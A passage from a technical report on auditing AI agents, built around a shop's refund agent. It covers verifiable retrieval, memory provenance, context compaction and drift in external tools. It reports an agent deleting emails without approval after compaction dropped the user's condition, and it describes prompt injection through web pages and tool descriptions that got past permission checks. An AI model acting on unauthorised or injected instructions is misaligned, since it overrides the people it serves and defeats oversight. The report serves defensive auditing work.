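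When an agent searches the live web, the operator can still fix the search provider and a list of permitted sites, but the pages themselves are input, like the weather station's report in PeerReview. If a stranger's blog says the shop takes returns for 60 days and the agent believes it, the false statement came from outside, but the shop made the mistake of letting its agent look for shop policy on the open web. Saved copies of the pages would show what the model read, though nobody could later find out what else the search engine might have returned.

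### Three records of one search

If the retriever returns five passages of about 2,000 bytes each, the operator could keep their text, the corpus version along with enough detail to repeat the search, or cryptographic proofs that the passages came from an agreed corpus.

| Record | What an auditor can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the passages | What the model read | Whether the text came from the agreed corpus, and whether the search missed a better passage |
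| Corpus version, query and settings, for a re-run | Whether the agreed search gives the same passages | Why the results differ, if they do |
| Merkle commitment with membership proofs | Whether each passage was in the agreed corpus | Whether the search missed a better passage |

Keeping the retrieved text takes about 10 kB for the search in the example. It lets an auditor see whether the model followed its documents and rerun the model on the same context.

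A corpus version and a query take up far less room in the log, but the operator has to keep every old version of the corpus. The re-run may also return different results even when nothing is wrong, because large systems usually search approximately. HNSW, a widely used index, is a graph that links each passage to some of its near neighbours. A search starts from a fixed entry point, moves to neighbours closer to the query, keeps a list of the best candidates and stops when it finds nothing better. It visits only a small fraction of the passages and can miss a good one if no promising path leads to it.

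Software builds the graph by inserting passages one at a time. Inserting them in a different order, or making different random choices while building, can produce different links from the same documents. Engineers who rebuild the index after a server failure may therefore change its results without editing any documents. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) defines a correct result relative to the index rather than the documents, because "a different index can yield a different result set".

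The usual measure of accuracy is recall, the share of the true k nearest passages that the search returns. Suppose the true top five for a query are passages 1 to 5, and two indexes of the same corpus each reach a recall of 0.8. The first may miss passage 2 and the second passage 4, so they have only three of the five best passages in common. If passage 4 is the returns policy, an agent using the second index won't see it.

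An operator can avoid most of this by saving the index with the documents and searching it with a deterministic algorithm. If the corpus is small, the operator can skip approximate search and compare the query with every vector. For 5,000 passages, vectors of 1,024 four-byte numbers take up about 20 MB, which an ordinary computer can search in full. The auditor's re-run should then match, apart from ties and rounding. For a million passages with vectors of 3,072 numbers, each full comparison has to read 12.3 GB, so larger operators have a reason to approximate.

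### Committing to a million passages

Haeberlen and colleagues faced a similar problem with large states, because a node's disk might hold far more data than the few blocks an audit needs. Their software library supports authenticated dictionaries, which let a node commit to a whole disk image and later hand over only the blocks the program accessed, along with evidence that they belong to the committed image.

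A Merkle tree, a standard way of building such a commitment, works in the same way for a corpus. With four passages p₁ to p₄ and the hash function H from PeerReview's log, the operator computes

L₁ = H(p₁), L₂ = H(p₂), L₃ = H(p₃), L₄ = H(p₄)

N₁₂ = H(L₁ ‖ L₂), N₃₄ = H(L₃ ‖ L₄)

root = H(N₁₂ ‖ N₃₄)

and publishes the root. To prove later that p₃ was in the corpus, the operator supplies p₃, L₄ and N₁₂. The auditor hashes p₃ to get L₃, joins it with L₄ to get N₃₄, joins N₁₂ with that, and compares the result with the published root. Changing "30 days" to "60 days" in p₃ would change L₃, N₃₄ and the root. The auditor never sees the other three passages.

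Each doubling of the corpus adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels above the passages can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them, so with about a million passages, each proof has 20 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, a proof takes 640 bytes, and proofs for five passages add about 3.2 kB to their text. Proofs for several passages can share hashes where their paths through the tree meet. In a twelve-item example in *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), proving one item takes four hashes, and proving seven together also takes four.

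The operator also has to choose what goes into each leaf. In the simple scheme that Zhou and colleagues start from, a leaf covers a passage's identifier, its links in the graph and its vector, but not its text. If the shop used this scheme unchanged, somebody could rewrite the returns page without changing the commitment, as long as they left the old vector in place. To audit what the model read, the operator has to include the text in the leaf as well.

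### Was it the right passage?

A membership proof is enough to check a disk read, because the program requests a block by its address. A search is meant to return the passages nearest to the query, and a membership proof shows only that a passage is in the corpus, not that it is among the nearest. If the shop's corpus contains the normal 30-day policy and an old page giving 60 days for December orders, a retriever could return the December page and four passages about postage. All five membership proofs would pass, but the model would not receive the rule that applied.

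To establish that the search returned the best matches, an auditor would have to rule out every other passage, which for a large corpus means the 12.3 GB comparison. Research on verifiable vector search therefore aims for the weaker guarantee that the service correctly ran the agreed approximate search, which may still miss the best passage.

One way to check this is to replay the search. The service sends the client every vector the search looked at, the links between them and their Merkle proofs. The client repeats the search on this small piece of the graph and accepts the result if it matches and the replay never needs a passage the service left out. With vectors of 3,072 numbers, Zhou and colleagues found that the evidence for a single query came to 77.61 MB, about 24,000 times the size of the five membership proofs. Raw vectors made up 93.1% of it. Their scheme replaces the vectors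 with short commitments and a combined proof of the distances, which cut data transfer by up to 99.2% compared with an earlier system.

This design assumes an honest data owner and a dishonest hosting company. That suits a shop that wants to check its cloud provider, but it doesn't protect a customer who suspects the shop. Two other systems protect the customer with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify a computation without seeing the private data behind it. The operator publishes a commitment to its index, then proves that a given result came from running the agreed search on that index.

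The system built by Avramov and colleagues took 0.8 seconds to prove one query over a million vectors, and the client checked the 16.5 kB proof in 40 milliseconds. With 100 million vectors, proving took 2.0 seconds. Those vectors had only 128 numbers each, but text embeddings usually have more. With vectors of 960 numbers, a proof took 36.7 seconds. In a full question-answering system with text embeddings, the most accurate setting took 13.3 seconds per query. Shortening the vectors to 128 numbers cut this to 4.3 seconds but lowered answer quality by 3.5 to 6.1 points.

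A shop could hardly accept such delays on every customer message, but it could accept them for a disputed refund. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for that use. The operator publishes a commitment for each snapshot of the corpus, answers queries at normal speed, and produces a proof only when somebody challenges a result. According to Avramov and colleagues, the system's search method finds the single nearest passage at most half the time on a standard test. That figure comes from a competitor, but the system's faster search method is known to give up some accuracy.

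A dishonest operator can still get around these proofs. Avramov and colleagues leave open whether the committed index is well formed, so an operator could commit to a graph in which no link leads to the returns page, and even a correctly run search would miss that page. Qiu and colleagues take the query's vector as given and don't prove that the embedding model computed it correctly. They also rely on other mechanisms, such as signed bulletins, to establish which snapshot is current. Both systems cover only the vector search, so a reranker would need a separate proof.

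For a few critical rules, the shop can avoid the problem. The harness could fetch the returns policy by name whenever a customer asks for a refund, as a program fetches a disk block by its address. An authenticated dictionary with one entry per name would let the auditor confirm that the harness fetched the right page and that its text is the agreed version.

### The returns page on 14 May

Suppose again that the shop committed on 1 May to a corpus with a 30-day returns page, and that the log for 14 May contains a passage with a 60-day returns period. If the shop cannot produce 20 hashes that lead from this passage to the 1 May root, the passage came from outside the agreed corpus and the shop is at fault.

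The shop may instead have edited the page on 13 May and published a new root the same day. The 60-day passage then has a valid proof under the new root. Re-running the search on the 13 May version returns the same passage, and a proof of the search would also pass. The auditor can see that the policy changed by comparing the two versions, but whether the shop was entitled to change it depends on how much notice it had agreed to give.

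It is also possible that nobody edited anything and the 60 days came from the old page about December orders. In that case, the proof passes even under the 1 May root. If a re-run on the saved index also returns the December page and misses the normal policy, the agent worked as agreed, and the shop's mistake was to keep two conflicting rules in one corpus or to set k too low for both to reach the model.

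If the re-run returns the 30-day policy but the log doesn't contain it, the retriever behaved differently on 14 May from the auditor's copy. Somebody may have shortened the search to save money, or engineers may have rebuilt the index between the refund and the audit. An auditor can't tell which happened from the documents' version number alone. Also having a commitment to the index from before 14 May would at least let the auditor rule out a rebuild.

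## Persistent memory: records the agent writes and reads later

The agent's persistent memory is harder to trace than the returns page. Shop staff wrote the page, so the shop can find out who changed it and why, but the agent writes most of its memory during ordinary conversations, in its own words. One possible cause of the 14 May refund was a note in memory that a manager allows exceptions for this customer. To judge the refund, an auditor has to find out how the note got there and whether it still matched what people had originally told the agent.

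### What an agent keeps between sessions

Ding and colleagues consider the word "memory" too narrow for what an always-on agent carries forward. Their account covers anything that outlasts a session and can shape or authorise a later action, including unfinished tasks and permissions as well as remembered facts.

| Kind of state | Example at the shop | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Events | The transcript of Tuesday's chat about a kettle | The store keeps growing and picks up private details |
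| Facts | The customer lives in Leeds | The customer moves |
| Preferences | The customer likes short replies | The agent applies the preference more widely than the customer meant |
| Skills | A saved routine for handling broken goods | The agent repeats the routine after circumstances have changed |
| Open commitments | A promise to reply by Friday | The agent resumes a task that somebody has cancelled |
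| Permissions | A manager's leave to waive postage until June | The agent acts on a permission that has lapsed |

Soar, an older program that modelled human thought, was designed to keep events, facts and skills in separate stores. In a language-model agent, they are often all text entries that differ only by a tag, so nothing in the software stops one kind from turning into another. Ding and colleagues give the example of a user's preference for fast checkout, which can turn over many conversations into permission to skip the confirmation before a purchase.

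They propose six questions, which they call axes, for any item of state. Here is how the six apply to the note about exceptions:

- Authority: what permits the item to influence an action? At this shop, only a manager can approve a late refund, so the note needs a link to a manager's decision.
- Scope: which users, tasks and periods does it cover? An exception for one kettle does not extend to the customer's next order.
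- Mutability: can somebody revise, replace or lock it, and does it expire? The manager may change their mind.
- Provenance: which source, time and transformations produced it? The claim may have come from the manager or from the customer.
- Recoverability: can the shop undo the item and the decisions it led to? If the note is false, the shop has to find every refund that relied on it.
- Actionability: is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment that the agent should carry out? The model could treat the note as something to check or as a rule to apply.

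Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the axes overlap. For instance, provenance is often the evidence for authority. But a note that reads only "manager allows exceptions" is not enough to settle any of the six.

### From a conversation to a note and back

During or after a conversation, the harness gives the transcript to a model and prompts it to write entries about what is worth keeping. A careful system checks these entries before saving them. Consolidation then merges material from one or more conversations into shorter records. For example, it might turn three orders for left-handed scissors into a record that the customer is left-handed, which may be wrong because the customer could have been buying presents. When a later message arrives, the harness retrieves matching entries, often with the same kind of vector search it uses for documents, and copies them into the context. The agent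 may later update or delete an entry, but summaries and embeddings made from a deleted entry may still hold its content.

Ding and colleagues also include auditing how the agent used an item and rolling back its effects, two stages that matter to an auditor. They coded 435 works by the stages each covers. Retrieval appears in 269 and writing in 200, but forgetting appears in 66 and rollback in 27. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery succeeds after memory has gone wrong, or what resources it takes. Authority is the rarest of the six axes, with 72 works.

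These counts involve judgement. On a sample of 236 works, a second coder's agreement with the original labels was 0.82 for stages and 0.74 for axes. But the imbalance probably isn't due to insufficient searching, because the researchers searched especially hard for work on permissions, deletion and rollback.

### Why memory is neither configuration nor input

In PeerReview's deterministic machines, the present state follows from a snapshot and the inputs since then:

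s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t)

An AI agent's memory doesn't work this way because a sampled model decides what to write. Let m_t be the note the model writes at step t, or nothing. Then

m_t ~ w_c(m | s_t, x_t)

s_{t+1} = u(s_t, x_t, m_t)

where w_c gives the probability of each possible note under configuration c, ~ means "drawn at random from", and u is the harness code that saves the note. The snapshot and the inputs now fix only how likely each later state is.

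Suppose that on 13 May the customer mentions in passing that a manager agreed to an exception. Here are three notes the model might write, with invented probabilities:

| Note after the 13 May session | Probability of this note | Probability of a refund on 14 May |
|---|---|---|
| Customer says a manager agreed to an exception | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Manager allows exceptions for this customer | 0.3 | 0.95 |
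| No note | 0.1 | 0.02 |

An auditor who reruns both days from a snapshot taken on 12 May should see a refund in 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 32% of the runs. An auditor who loads the note the agent actually wrote and reruns only 14 May should see a refund in 95% of the runs. The 32% is how often the agreed agent would end up paying after what this customer told it, and the 95% is how often it would pay with the note already in place. The number of possible histories also grows quickly, since three possible notes after each session give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of notes after ten sessions.

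The note is an output of one session that becomes part of the context in another, so it is neither plain input nor plain configuration. An auditor has to take the weather station's report as given, but can ask whether the agent should have written this note after this conversation. Unlike with configuration, nobody could specify the note before the run, and ordinary use keeps changing it.

One option is to divide memory into three parts. The prompt for writing notes, the model that writes them and the code that merges them are configuration. Each write is an action, which the auditor judges against the conversation that led to it. The resulting store is state. If the log includes every write, the auditor can rebuild the store from a snapshot, because the harness code u is still deterministic, and can then detect an entry added from outside. An operator who runs its own copy of the model and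 keeps every random seed might be able to recompute the notes as well, but one that rents its model usually can't.

### Four authors of one note

The harness will usually record the agent as the writer of the note, no matter who supplied the content. The claim that a manager allows exceptions could have come from the operator, the user, an outsider or the agent itself, and the verdict on the refund depends on which of them it was.

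| Source of the claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A manager entered the exception through a staff screen | The agent followed a decision by the shop, so it did not deviate |
| User | The customer claimed that a manager had agreed, and the agent left out "the customer says" | The agent made an error when it wrote the note, and the customer answers for the claim if it was false |
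| Outsider | The agent read the claim in an email or on a web page and saved it | The shop let a stranger's text pass for its own decision, and the stranger answers for any deception |
| Agent | The model generalised from one earlier refund | The model made an error when it wrote the note, and the shop answers for its agent |

The model's context on 14 May was the same in all four cases, so replaying that day won't show which one occurred. If the claim came from the user, an outsider or the agent, the mistake happened in an earlier session and led to the refund.

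A note that a manager enters into memory serves the same purpose as a line in the instructions, so the parties should require the same notice for it as for any other configuration change. Otherwise the shop could change its refund policy through memory without changing its instructions, much as it could through the returns page under the narrow rule.

Once an agent saves text written by an outsider, that text can affect what the agent does later on other websites. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the instructions hidden in it, and later recalled them on other websites, where they got past permission checks.

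In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose labelling each entry with what its source entitles the agent to do. An authorised entry can support a user's facts, preferences, decisions or instructions. An attested entry records what a trusted source reported, but does not show what the user wants. For example, a calendar can show that Tuesday afternoon is free, but not that the user intends to book it. An unendorsed entry may serve as background, but cannot justify a protected action unless the user approves.

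In tests by Zhan and colleagues, whatever the user states directly counts as authorised. If the shop adopted this rule unchanged, customers could approve their own refunds, because they are the support agent's users. The researchers do say that each deployment has to set its own policy for the labels. The shop could let customers authorise changes to their own address and preferences, but accept approval for a late refund only from a manager's staff account.

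### Constraints that compaction loses

An agent's state can go wrong even if nobody lies or makes a bad decision. Suppose a manager joins a long conversation and tells the agent to refund this order but to ask before refunding any other. The context fills up, the harness compacts it, and the summary keeps the approval but drops the condition. Shah and Kathrotia warn that if the harness later extracts notes from the summary, the error becomes a stored fact.

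Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, call such a condition a side constraint, meaning one that governs how the agent should do a task and stays in force until somebody revokes it. To test one, they asked an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". After the context passed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the harness compacted it and sent a short message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

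The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. Only 25 of the summaries kept the approval requirement. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the requirement (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). Repeating the requirement after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the missing text does not explain all of the deletions.

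Wang and colleagues then measured the loss more widely with a test suite called ConPact. They placed 15 constraints in 50 long conversations in each of three settings (chat, tool use and research), which gave 750 cases per setting, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each constraint was still present after compaction. The compactors kept 17% of the constraints on average, but results varied widely. On conversations of 220,000 tokens, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in its best result and 6.7% in its worst.

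Some features of the main test made it hard. The constraint appeared once, in the first message, and most compactors did better when it came near the end. In the tool-use setting, retention reached about 90% when the conversation was only 10,000 tokens long. The researchers had also stitched the chat and tool-use conversations together from shorter ones, which may be harder to summarise than one continuous job. However, compactors also lost constraints in unstitched coding sessions, where none kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints taken from real issue reports. The researchers could not afford to run the test on newer models with context windows of a million tokens.

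Whether constraints survive seems to depend on whether the user's own messages do. Shah and Kathrotia suggest instead that constraints are lost because the context is rewritten, not because it is shortened. They cite a comparison in which replacing old tool results with placeholders solved as many programming tasks as summarising did, but that comparison measured solved tasks, not surviving constraints. One of the compactors that Wang and colleagues tested keeps the last five turns and rewrites nothing, yet it lost nearly every constraint that appeared early.

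Wang and colleagues propose a repair that follows this idea. A small model reads each user message as it arrives and copies any constraint to a separate list, which the harness attaches to the summary. This kept more than 90% of the constraints in all three settings, and another model then complied with them in 93.4% to 96.3% of cases. The list suits an assistant with one trusted user. At the shop, the same extractor might also preserve a customer's demand that the agent pay refunds without asking anyone, so it would need information about whose instructions count.

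An auditor who looks only at the compacted context will find no rule the agent broke. The auditor has to start the comparison from the full transcript, where the manager's condition still appears. If the agreed compactor dropped the condition, the model that wrote the summary made the error, and it is fair to ask the operator why such an important condition existed only as text in the conversation.

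### Claims that lose their source

Consolidation can keep a claim while dropping the limits on its use. For example, "The customer says a manager agreed" may become "manager allows exceptions". Zhan and colleagues call this authority collapse. The claim may be true, but the agent can no longer tell a report of an approval from the approval itself.

The researchers tested for this by writing seven pairs of variants for each of 50 simulated customer-service conversations, which made 350 pairs. Both variants in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task. In one, the user states the claim directly, and in the other it comes only from a source that cannot authorise the later action, such as a third party's report or a suggestion by the assistant. The researchers then ran seven consolidation prompts on seven models, making 49 combinations, and had another model judge whether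 the resulting notes gave the claim more authority than its source allowed.

This happened in 48 of the 49 combinations, but a combination counts if it made the mistake even once in 350 cases. On average, the mistake occurred in 17.8% of cases. The notes left out the claim altogether in 74.0% of cases and kept it with its limits intact in 8.2%. So when a claim from an unauthorised source did get into memory, it had lost its limits about two times in three (17.8 out of 26.0). The one combination without the mistake had kept none of these claims.

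A further test showed that much of the apparent safety came from the model leaving claims out of its notes. When the researchers required the model to keep the claim, the error rate rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. When they also told it to record who made the claim, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed it, the rate fell to 9.9%, while the notes kept about as many claims as before.

Zhan and colleagues then gave the notes directly to seven models to act on. When a note didn't mention its source, the models took the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases and the corresponding authorised action in 49.4%, so they could not tell the two apart. Writing the source into the note reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5%. Attaching a separate label that recorded the entry's authority reduced them to 5.8%, or 2.7% if the note also mentioned the source. In both cases, the models carried out authorised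 actions slightly more often than without the label. For the shop, this suggests that writing "customer says" in a note offers some protection, but a label that the model receives separately from the text offers much more.

Labels also worked in a complete pipeline, where a model assigned them automatically. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and successful authorised actions went from 139 to 140. On the 70 pairs that the researchers held out for the final test, unauthorised actions fell from 10 to none.

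These results warrant caution. The study tested prompts adapted from memory products such as Mem0 and Letta, not the products themselves. Each test conversation also contained only one planted claim, with a clear source, and the labelling model only had to find the message that supported it. A real customer may quote a manager, forward an email and add an opinion in one message, which could make the source harder to judge. Giving every note the label of the least trusted source in the conversation would avoid such judgements, but in the tests this blocked nearly all authorised actions along with the unauthorised ones.

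### Notes that outlive the facts

A note can be accurate when the agent writes it and wrong by the time the agent reads it. Suppose that on 13 May the manager allowed exceptions to the 30-day refund limit, then withdrew them on 20 May. An append-only store, which never removes entries, now holds both decisions. The two notes use similar words, so a search may return only the older one, and the agent would then pay a refund that the manager has forbidden. Without memory, the agent would have applied the 30-day limit.

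*TEPA* (2026), a paper on revoking old memories, provides some evidence that this happens. According to Shah and Kathrotia, it compared memory stores on facts that changed over time, and agents with append-only stores did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Revoking the contradicted entries kept the agent accurate. Shah and Kathrotia give no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear from their account.

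Deleting every note after a fixed period, such as 90 days, would not keep an agent's memory current, because facts go out of date at different speeds. A customer's address may stay correct for ten years, while a manager's permission may last only an afternoon. Ding and colleagues observe that an agent can score highly on memory tests for following a user's stated preferences even if it has no way to drop one that the user has withdrawn.

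After 20 May, the agent should no longer act on the exception in the note. But if the shop erases the note, an auditor who examines the 14 May refund will find a payment outside the limit with no explanation. The shop therefore has to keep the note in its history but out of the agent's context.

### State left on the model server

A harness sometimes abandons a course of action that an agent has started. It may restore the files, delete the abandoned turns from the transcript and continue from an earlier point. For a complete rollback, it also has to undo any notes the agent wrote during those turns. Even then, something can remain on the inference server, the machine that runs the model.

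A language model produces each new token using numbers, called keys and values, that it has computed for every earlier token. Recomputing them on every call would be slow, so the server saves them in a KV cache. If the harness deletes some turns but the server keeps their keys and values, the model can still use text that no longer appears in the request.

*Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026), by Zhang and Yang, measured the effect on seven families of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Shah and Kathrotia report that the leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of the 63 cases (40%) that Zhang and Yang audited, even though the request did not include the discarded tokens. Rebuilding the cache fixed every failure. Restoring a saved copy from the right turn also worked, and it did not require clearing the whole cache.

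Earlier, the agent's policy was π_c(a | s, x), with configuration c, state s and input x. An auditor would normally take s to be the transcript and the notes in memory. With a stateful server, the policy is really

π_c(a | s, x, z)

where z is the cache. As long as z comes only from the text in the current request, the auditor can leave it out, because s and x already determine it. After an incomplete rollback, z also depends on deleted text. It is therefore state, but it appears neither in the configuration nor in the request, which is what most logs record.

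At the shop, the harness might let the agent draft a reply assuming a manager has approved the refund, then drop the draft because no manager has. If the cache from that draft survives, the model may pay the refund anyway. The log would show a 30-day limit, a delivery 45 days earlier and no exception, so the payment would look like a model error. Rerunning the logged request on a fresh server would probably produce a refusal, and the auditor might attribute the difference to chance. The fault would lie with whoever runs the server, which may be a company the shop cannot inspect.

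Shah and Kathrotia expect this failure mainly in sessions where the server deliberately keeps its state between turns, though they did not measure this. Many servers reuse saved keys and values only where the saved text exactly matches the start of the new request, which should exclude deleted turns. The 63 cases don't show how often the problem occurs in commercial services. When a provider hides its cache, Shah and Kathrotia recommend noting this in the log and, after a rollback, resending the prompt without any server state or with a new opening that prevents a match.

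### A draft format for memory records

In July 2026, *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) proposed a common memory format that would not depend on any one model or database. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Infantado and Leroux state that it is not a standard, the product of a working group or a published RFC (a document in the series of finished internet specifications), and it expires on 20 January 2027. The draft is one of several such proposals. In August 2026, *Signed Memory Projection Records for Verifiable AI Context Delivery* (Ferro and Schrock, 2026) proposed signed records of exactly which memory content a system delivered to a model, while *Agent Persistent State Profile* (Gaikwad, 2026) addressed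 how to store agent state.

In Infantado and Leroux's scheme, each item has a permanent identifier, and each version of it has its own. Nobody may overwrite a version. If consolidation shortens "the customer says a manager agreed" to "manager allows exceptions", the system must create a new version and keep the old one, so an auditor can see both. Each version records the actor responsible for it. A separate provenance field records the source of the content, the evidence for it and any earlier item it came from. Separate fields are useful for the note about exceptions because the agent is the actor but the customer may be the source.

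A ledger records each change to the memory as an event, in order, and nobody may silently rewrite it. It also records some events that leave the memory unchanged, such as rebuilding a search index. That could help an auditor check whether engineers rebuilt an index between a refund and the audit.

Each item also has four separate states, which record whether it is current, whether its content is still available, how long the operator must keep it, and whether anyone has confirmed it. By default, a search returns only items that are current, available, within their retention period and "corroborated", meaning that supporting evidence or an authorised review exists. Infantado and Leroux add that corroboration does not guarantee truth. A note that rested only on the customer's word would be "unverified", so the agent would not normally have seen it on 14 May. After the manager withdrew the exception,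 the note would become "superseded", which hides it from ordinary searches but keeps it in the history.

This depends on the software filling in the fields correctly. The draft explicitly does not guarantee how well a system extracts memories from conversations, so a model could still name the manager as the source when the customer made the claim. The format also treats the context as temporary, so it largely excludes compaction, and it has no field for a cache on the model server.

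The ledger also wouldn't be enough for a customer who distrusts the shop, because the draft permits hashes and signatures but doesn't require them. A shop could follow the format and still alter its ledger before an audit, with no fingerprint like those in PeerReview to expose the change.

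## Outputs of external tools and other agents

Two possible causes of the 14 May refund lie outside the shop. The order tool may have returned 20 April as the delivery date for a kettle that had arrived on 30 March, or the customer's agent may have claimed an approval that nobody gave. In either case the shop's agent would have acted on a false reply, but the shop may still share the fault, because it chose the tool, accepted the text that describes it to the model, and decided which claims its agent may rely on. An auditor has to distinguish these choices from the false reply.

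### Three things called "the tool"

When the shop's staff talk about the order tool, they may mean its definition, its service or its output. The definition is the text that gives the model the tool's name, what it does and which arguments it takes. The service is the code that runs when the harness calls the tool, together with the data that the code looks up. The output is what one call returns, such as "delivered 20 April".

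| Part of the tool | What the shop can fix before a run | What an auditor can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The whole text | Compare the text in the context with the saved copy |
| Service that the shop runs | The code, but not the incoming orders | Run the same code again |
| Service that a supplier runs | The supplier, the address and a version number | Test how the service behaves now |
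| Output of one call | Usually nothing | Read the log |

A tool's definition belongs to the configuration because it is part of the prompt and its wording can steer the model. But many agents get their definitions from other companies through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and tools that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server offers a set of tools, and the harness passes their descriptions to the model, so a supplier who edits a description also edits part of the shop's prompt. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) lists attacks that hide instructions for the model in these descriptions. The shop can protect itself by loading a saved copy of each definition and stopping for a review when the server offers a different one.

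Auditors also need a saved copy of the tool definitions the model read, because they cannot look these up in the public MCP registry, even if they know the server's name and version. Kraishan collected the entire registry in August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. None of the records contains a tool definition, because the registry has no field for one.

Most outputs can only be logged, not recomputed, because they depend on facts that change. But if the shop runs its own calculator for partial refunds, an auditor can recompute any result from the code and the arguments, just as they can repeat a search on a saved corpus.

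The list of tools available to an agent is part of its configuration, and choosing one is an action by the model. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that draws on 23 experts, recommends recording both what an agent could have used and what it did use. It compares this with Android, where apps often request more permissions than they use. If the shop's agent could have checked the courier's tracking page before paying $400 but didn't, only a record of both would show it.

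### New behaviour under an old name

A supplier can change a remote service without changing its name, address or definition. Outsiders have difficulty measuring how often this happens, and the available figures cover different parts of the problem.

Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. Between versions, 51.1% changed their description, packages or address, and 40.6% changed their description or destination silently, keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases (4.2%), the server's address moved to a different host under the same registry name. Some of these changes must be harmless, since correcting a typo in a description would count. Kraishan did not run the servers, so the figures describe what they advertise, not how they behave.

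*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents cope with changing servers, tracked remote servers for twelve weeks and found that the share still working fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. Of the tools that servers offered at the start, 32.5% had changed by the latest version and 22.1% had been withdrawn or marked as obsolete. An auditor who tries to repeat a call a few months later may find that the tool or server is no longer available.

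In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded how 59 tools on 16 published servers answered a set of test calls, then repeated the calls eleven times over eleven weeks with the version numbers held fixed. Seven tools stopped matching their recorded answers, three of them after the same version was reinstalled. A different answer is not necessarily a mistake, because a tool that looks something up should answer differently when the facts change. But the results show that a tool's behaviour can change while its version number stays the same.

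A change to a tool can also alter what a call means. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compared two releases of GitHub's MCP server. Both accept a request to create a code repository that gives only a name, but version 1.4 makes the repository private and version 1.3 makes it public. If a model writes the call after reading the 1.4 definition and the operator then rolls the server back to 1.3, the call creates a public repository. The model's call was correct for the definition it had read, and the older server behaved as its own definition described. The fault lies with whoever let a call written for one version reach the other. Explicitly requesting a private repository worked in both versions, so a harness that fills in every optional argument would avoid this problem. It would not prevent all such problems, because the paper also found releases of another server whose relevant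 definitions matched but whose effects differed.

A hash of a tool's definition cannot reveal a change that affects only the tool's behaviour, so Chen and colleagues propose checking its answers. Their system, ProbeID, stores a tool's answers to a set of test calls when an operator adopts the tool. Later it resends a random sample of these calls, removes fields that always vary, such as timestamps, from the answers, and compares them with the stored ones.

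If a changed service answers a share p of calls differently, the chance that m randomly chosen test calls all miss the change is about (1 − p)^m. With 64 calls, this is about 4% when p = 5% and 53% when p = 1%. In the researchers' tests, 64 calls with exact comparison caught every change that the bank of test calls could reveal, but two changed tools always passed because no call in the bank touched what had changed. A service that secretly copied customers' data elsewhere while answering as before would pass too. The method suits an order lookup better than a refund tool, because testing a refund tool might pay out real money.

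When the researchers put the check in front of a working agent, tasks that used corrupted data fell from 15 of 16 to 9 of 16, but the agent's measured task success did not change. An operator who watches only task success might therefore miss a service that has started returning corrupted data.

A remote service is therefore part configuration and part input. The supplier's name, the service's address and version, and the expected answers to test calls are configuration, since the shop can write them down beforehand. Whatever the service does when the agent calls it is input. If the supplier changes the service without notice, the shop has not deviated from the agreed agent, although a customer may fairly ask why the shop never tested a tool that decides refunds.

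### Tools that are models, and files the agent wrote

Suppose the shop rents a service that looks at a photograph of a broken kettle and returns "damaged in transit" or "worn by use", and the service uses a model that samples its answers. The same photograph might then get different answers on two days even though nobody has changed anything, so repeating a call once reveals little about whether the service is different. An auditor would have to repeat the call many times and compare the proportions of each answer with earlier ones. Chen and colleagues found that when answers vary a lot at random, comparing whole sets of them works better than comparing them one by one.

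If the shop runs this model itself, the weights and prompt are configuration and the verdict is the shop's own act. If another company runs it, the verdict is an input, but unlike a weather reading, it is a judgement that the shop's agent would otherwise have made. An operator could move every awkward decision into rented models and call the results outside facts, so the parties should include any such model on their agreed list of items and set a notice period for changes to it.

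It can also be unclear what the rented model received, because requests often pass through gateways that rewrite them. *AEX* (2026) proposes a format in which the model's provider signs hashes of the request and the answer. Each gateway adds a signed record linking the request it received to the one it passed on. If the shop sent a sharp photograph and a gateway shrank it, an auditor could see where the request changed.

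When an agent opens a file that it wrote earlier, the log shows the agent's own text as the output of a file tool. For example, the agent might save a list of pending refunds on 12 May and open it on 14 May. If the harness hashes the file at each save and open, the auditor can compare the two hashes. If they match, the file is state carried over from 12 May, and the auditor goes back to judge what the agent wrote then. If they differ and the log contains no other write by the agent, somebody else changed the file, and the new text is input. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend keeping a full copy of any memory that the agent can write to.

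A file the agent saved can contain other people's claims, even if its hash matches. If the agent downloaded a supplier's list of delivery dates and saved it, the dates are still the supplier's claims when the agent reads them back. *Epistemic Guard* (2026), a system for recording tool calls and protecting memory, sorts content by origin for this reason. It separates what a user stated, what a tool verified, what the model inferred, what the model merely narrated and what came from untrusted tool text.

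### Wrong outputs that look right

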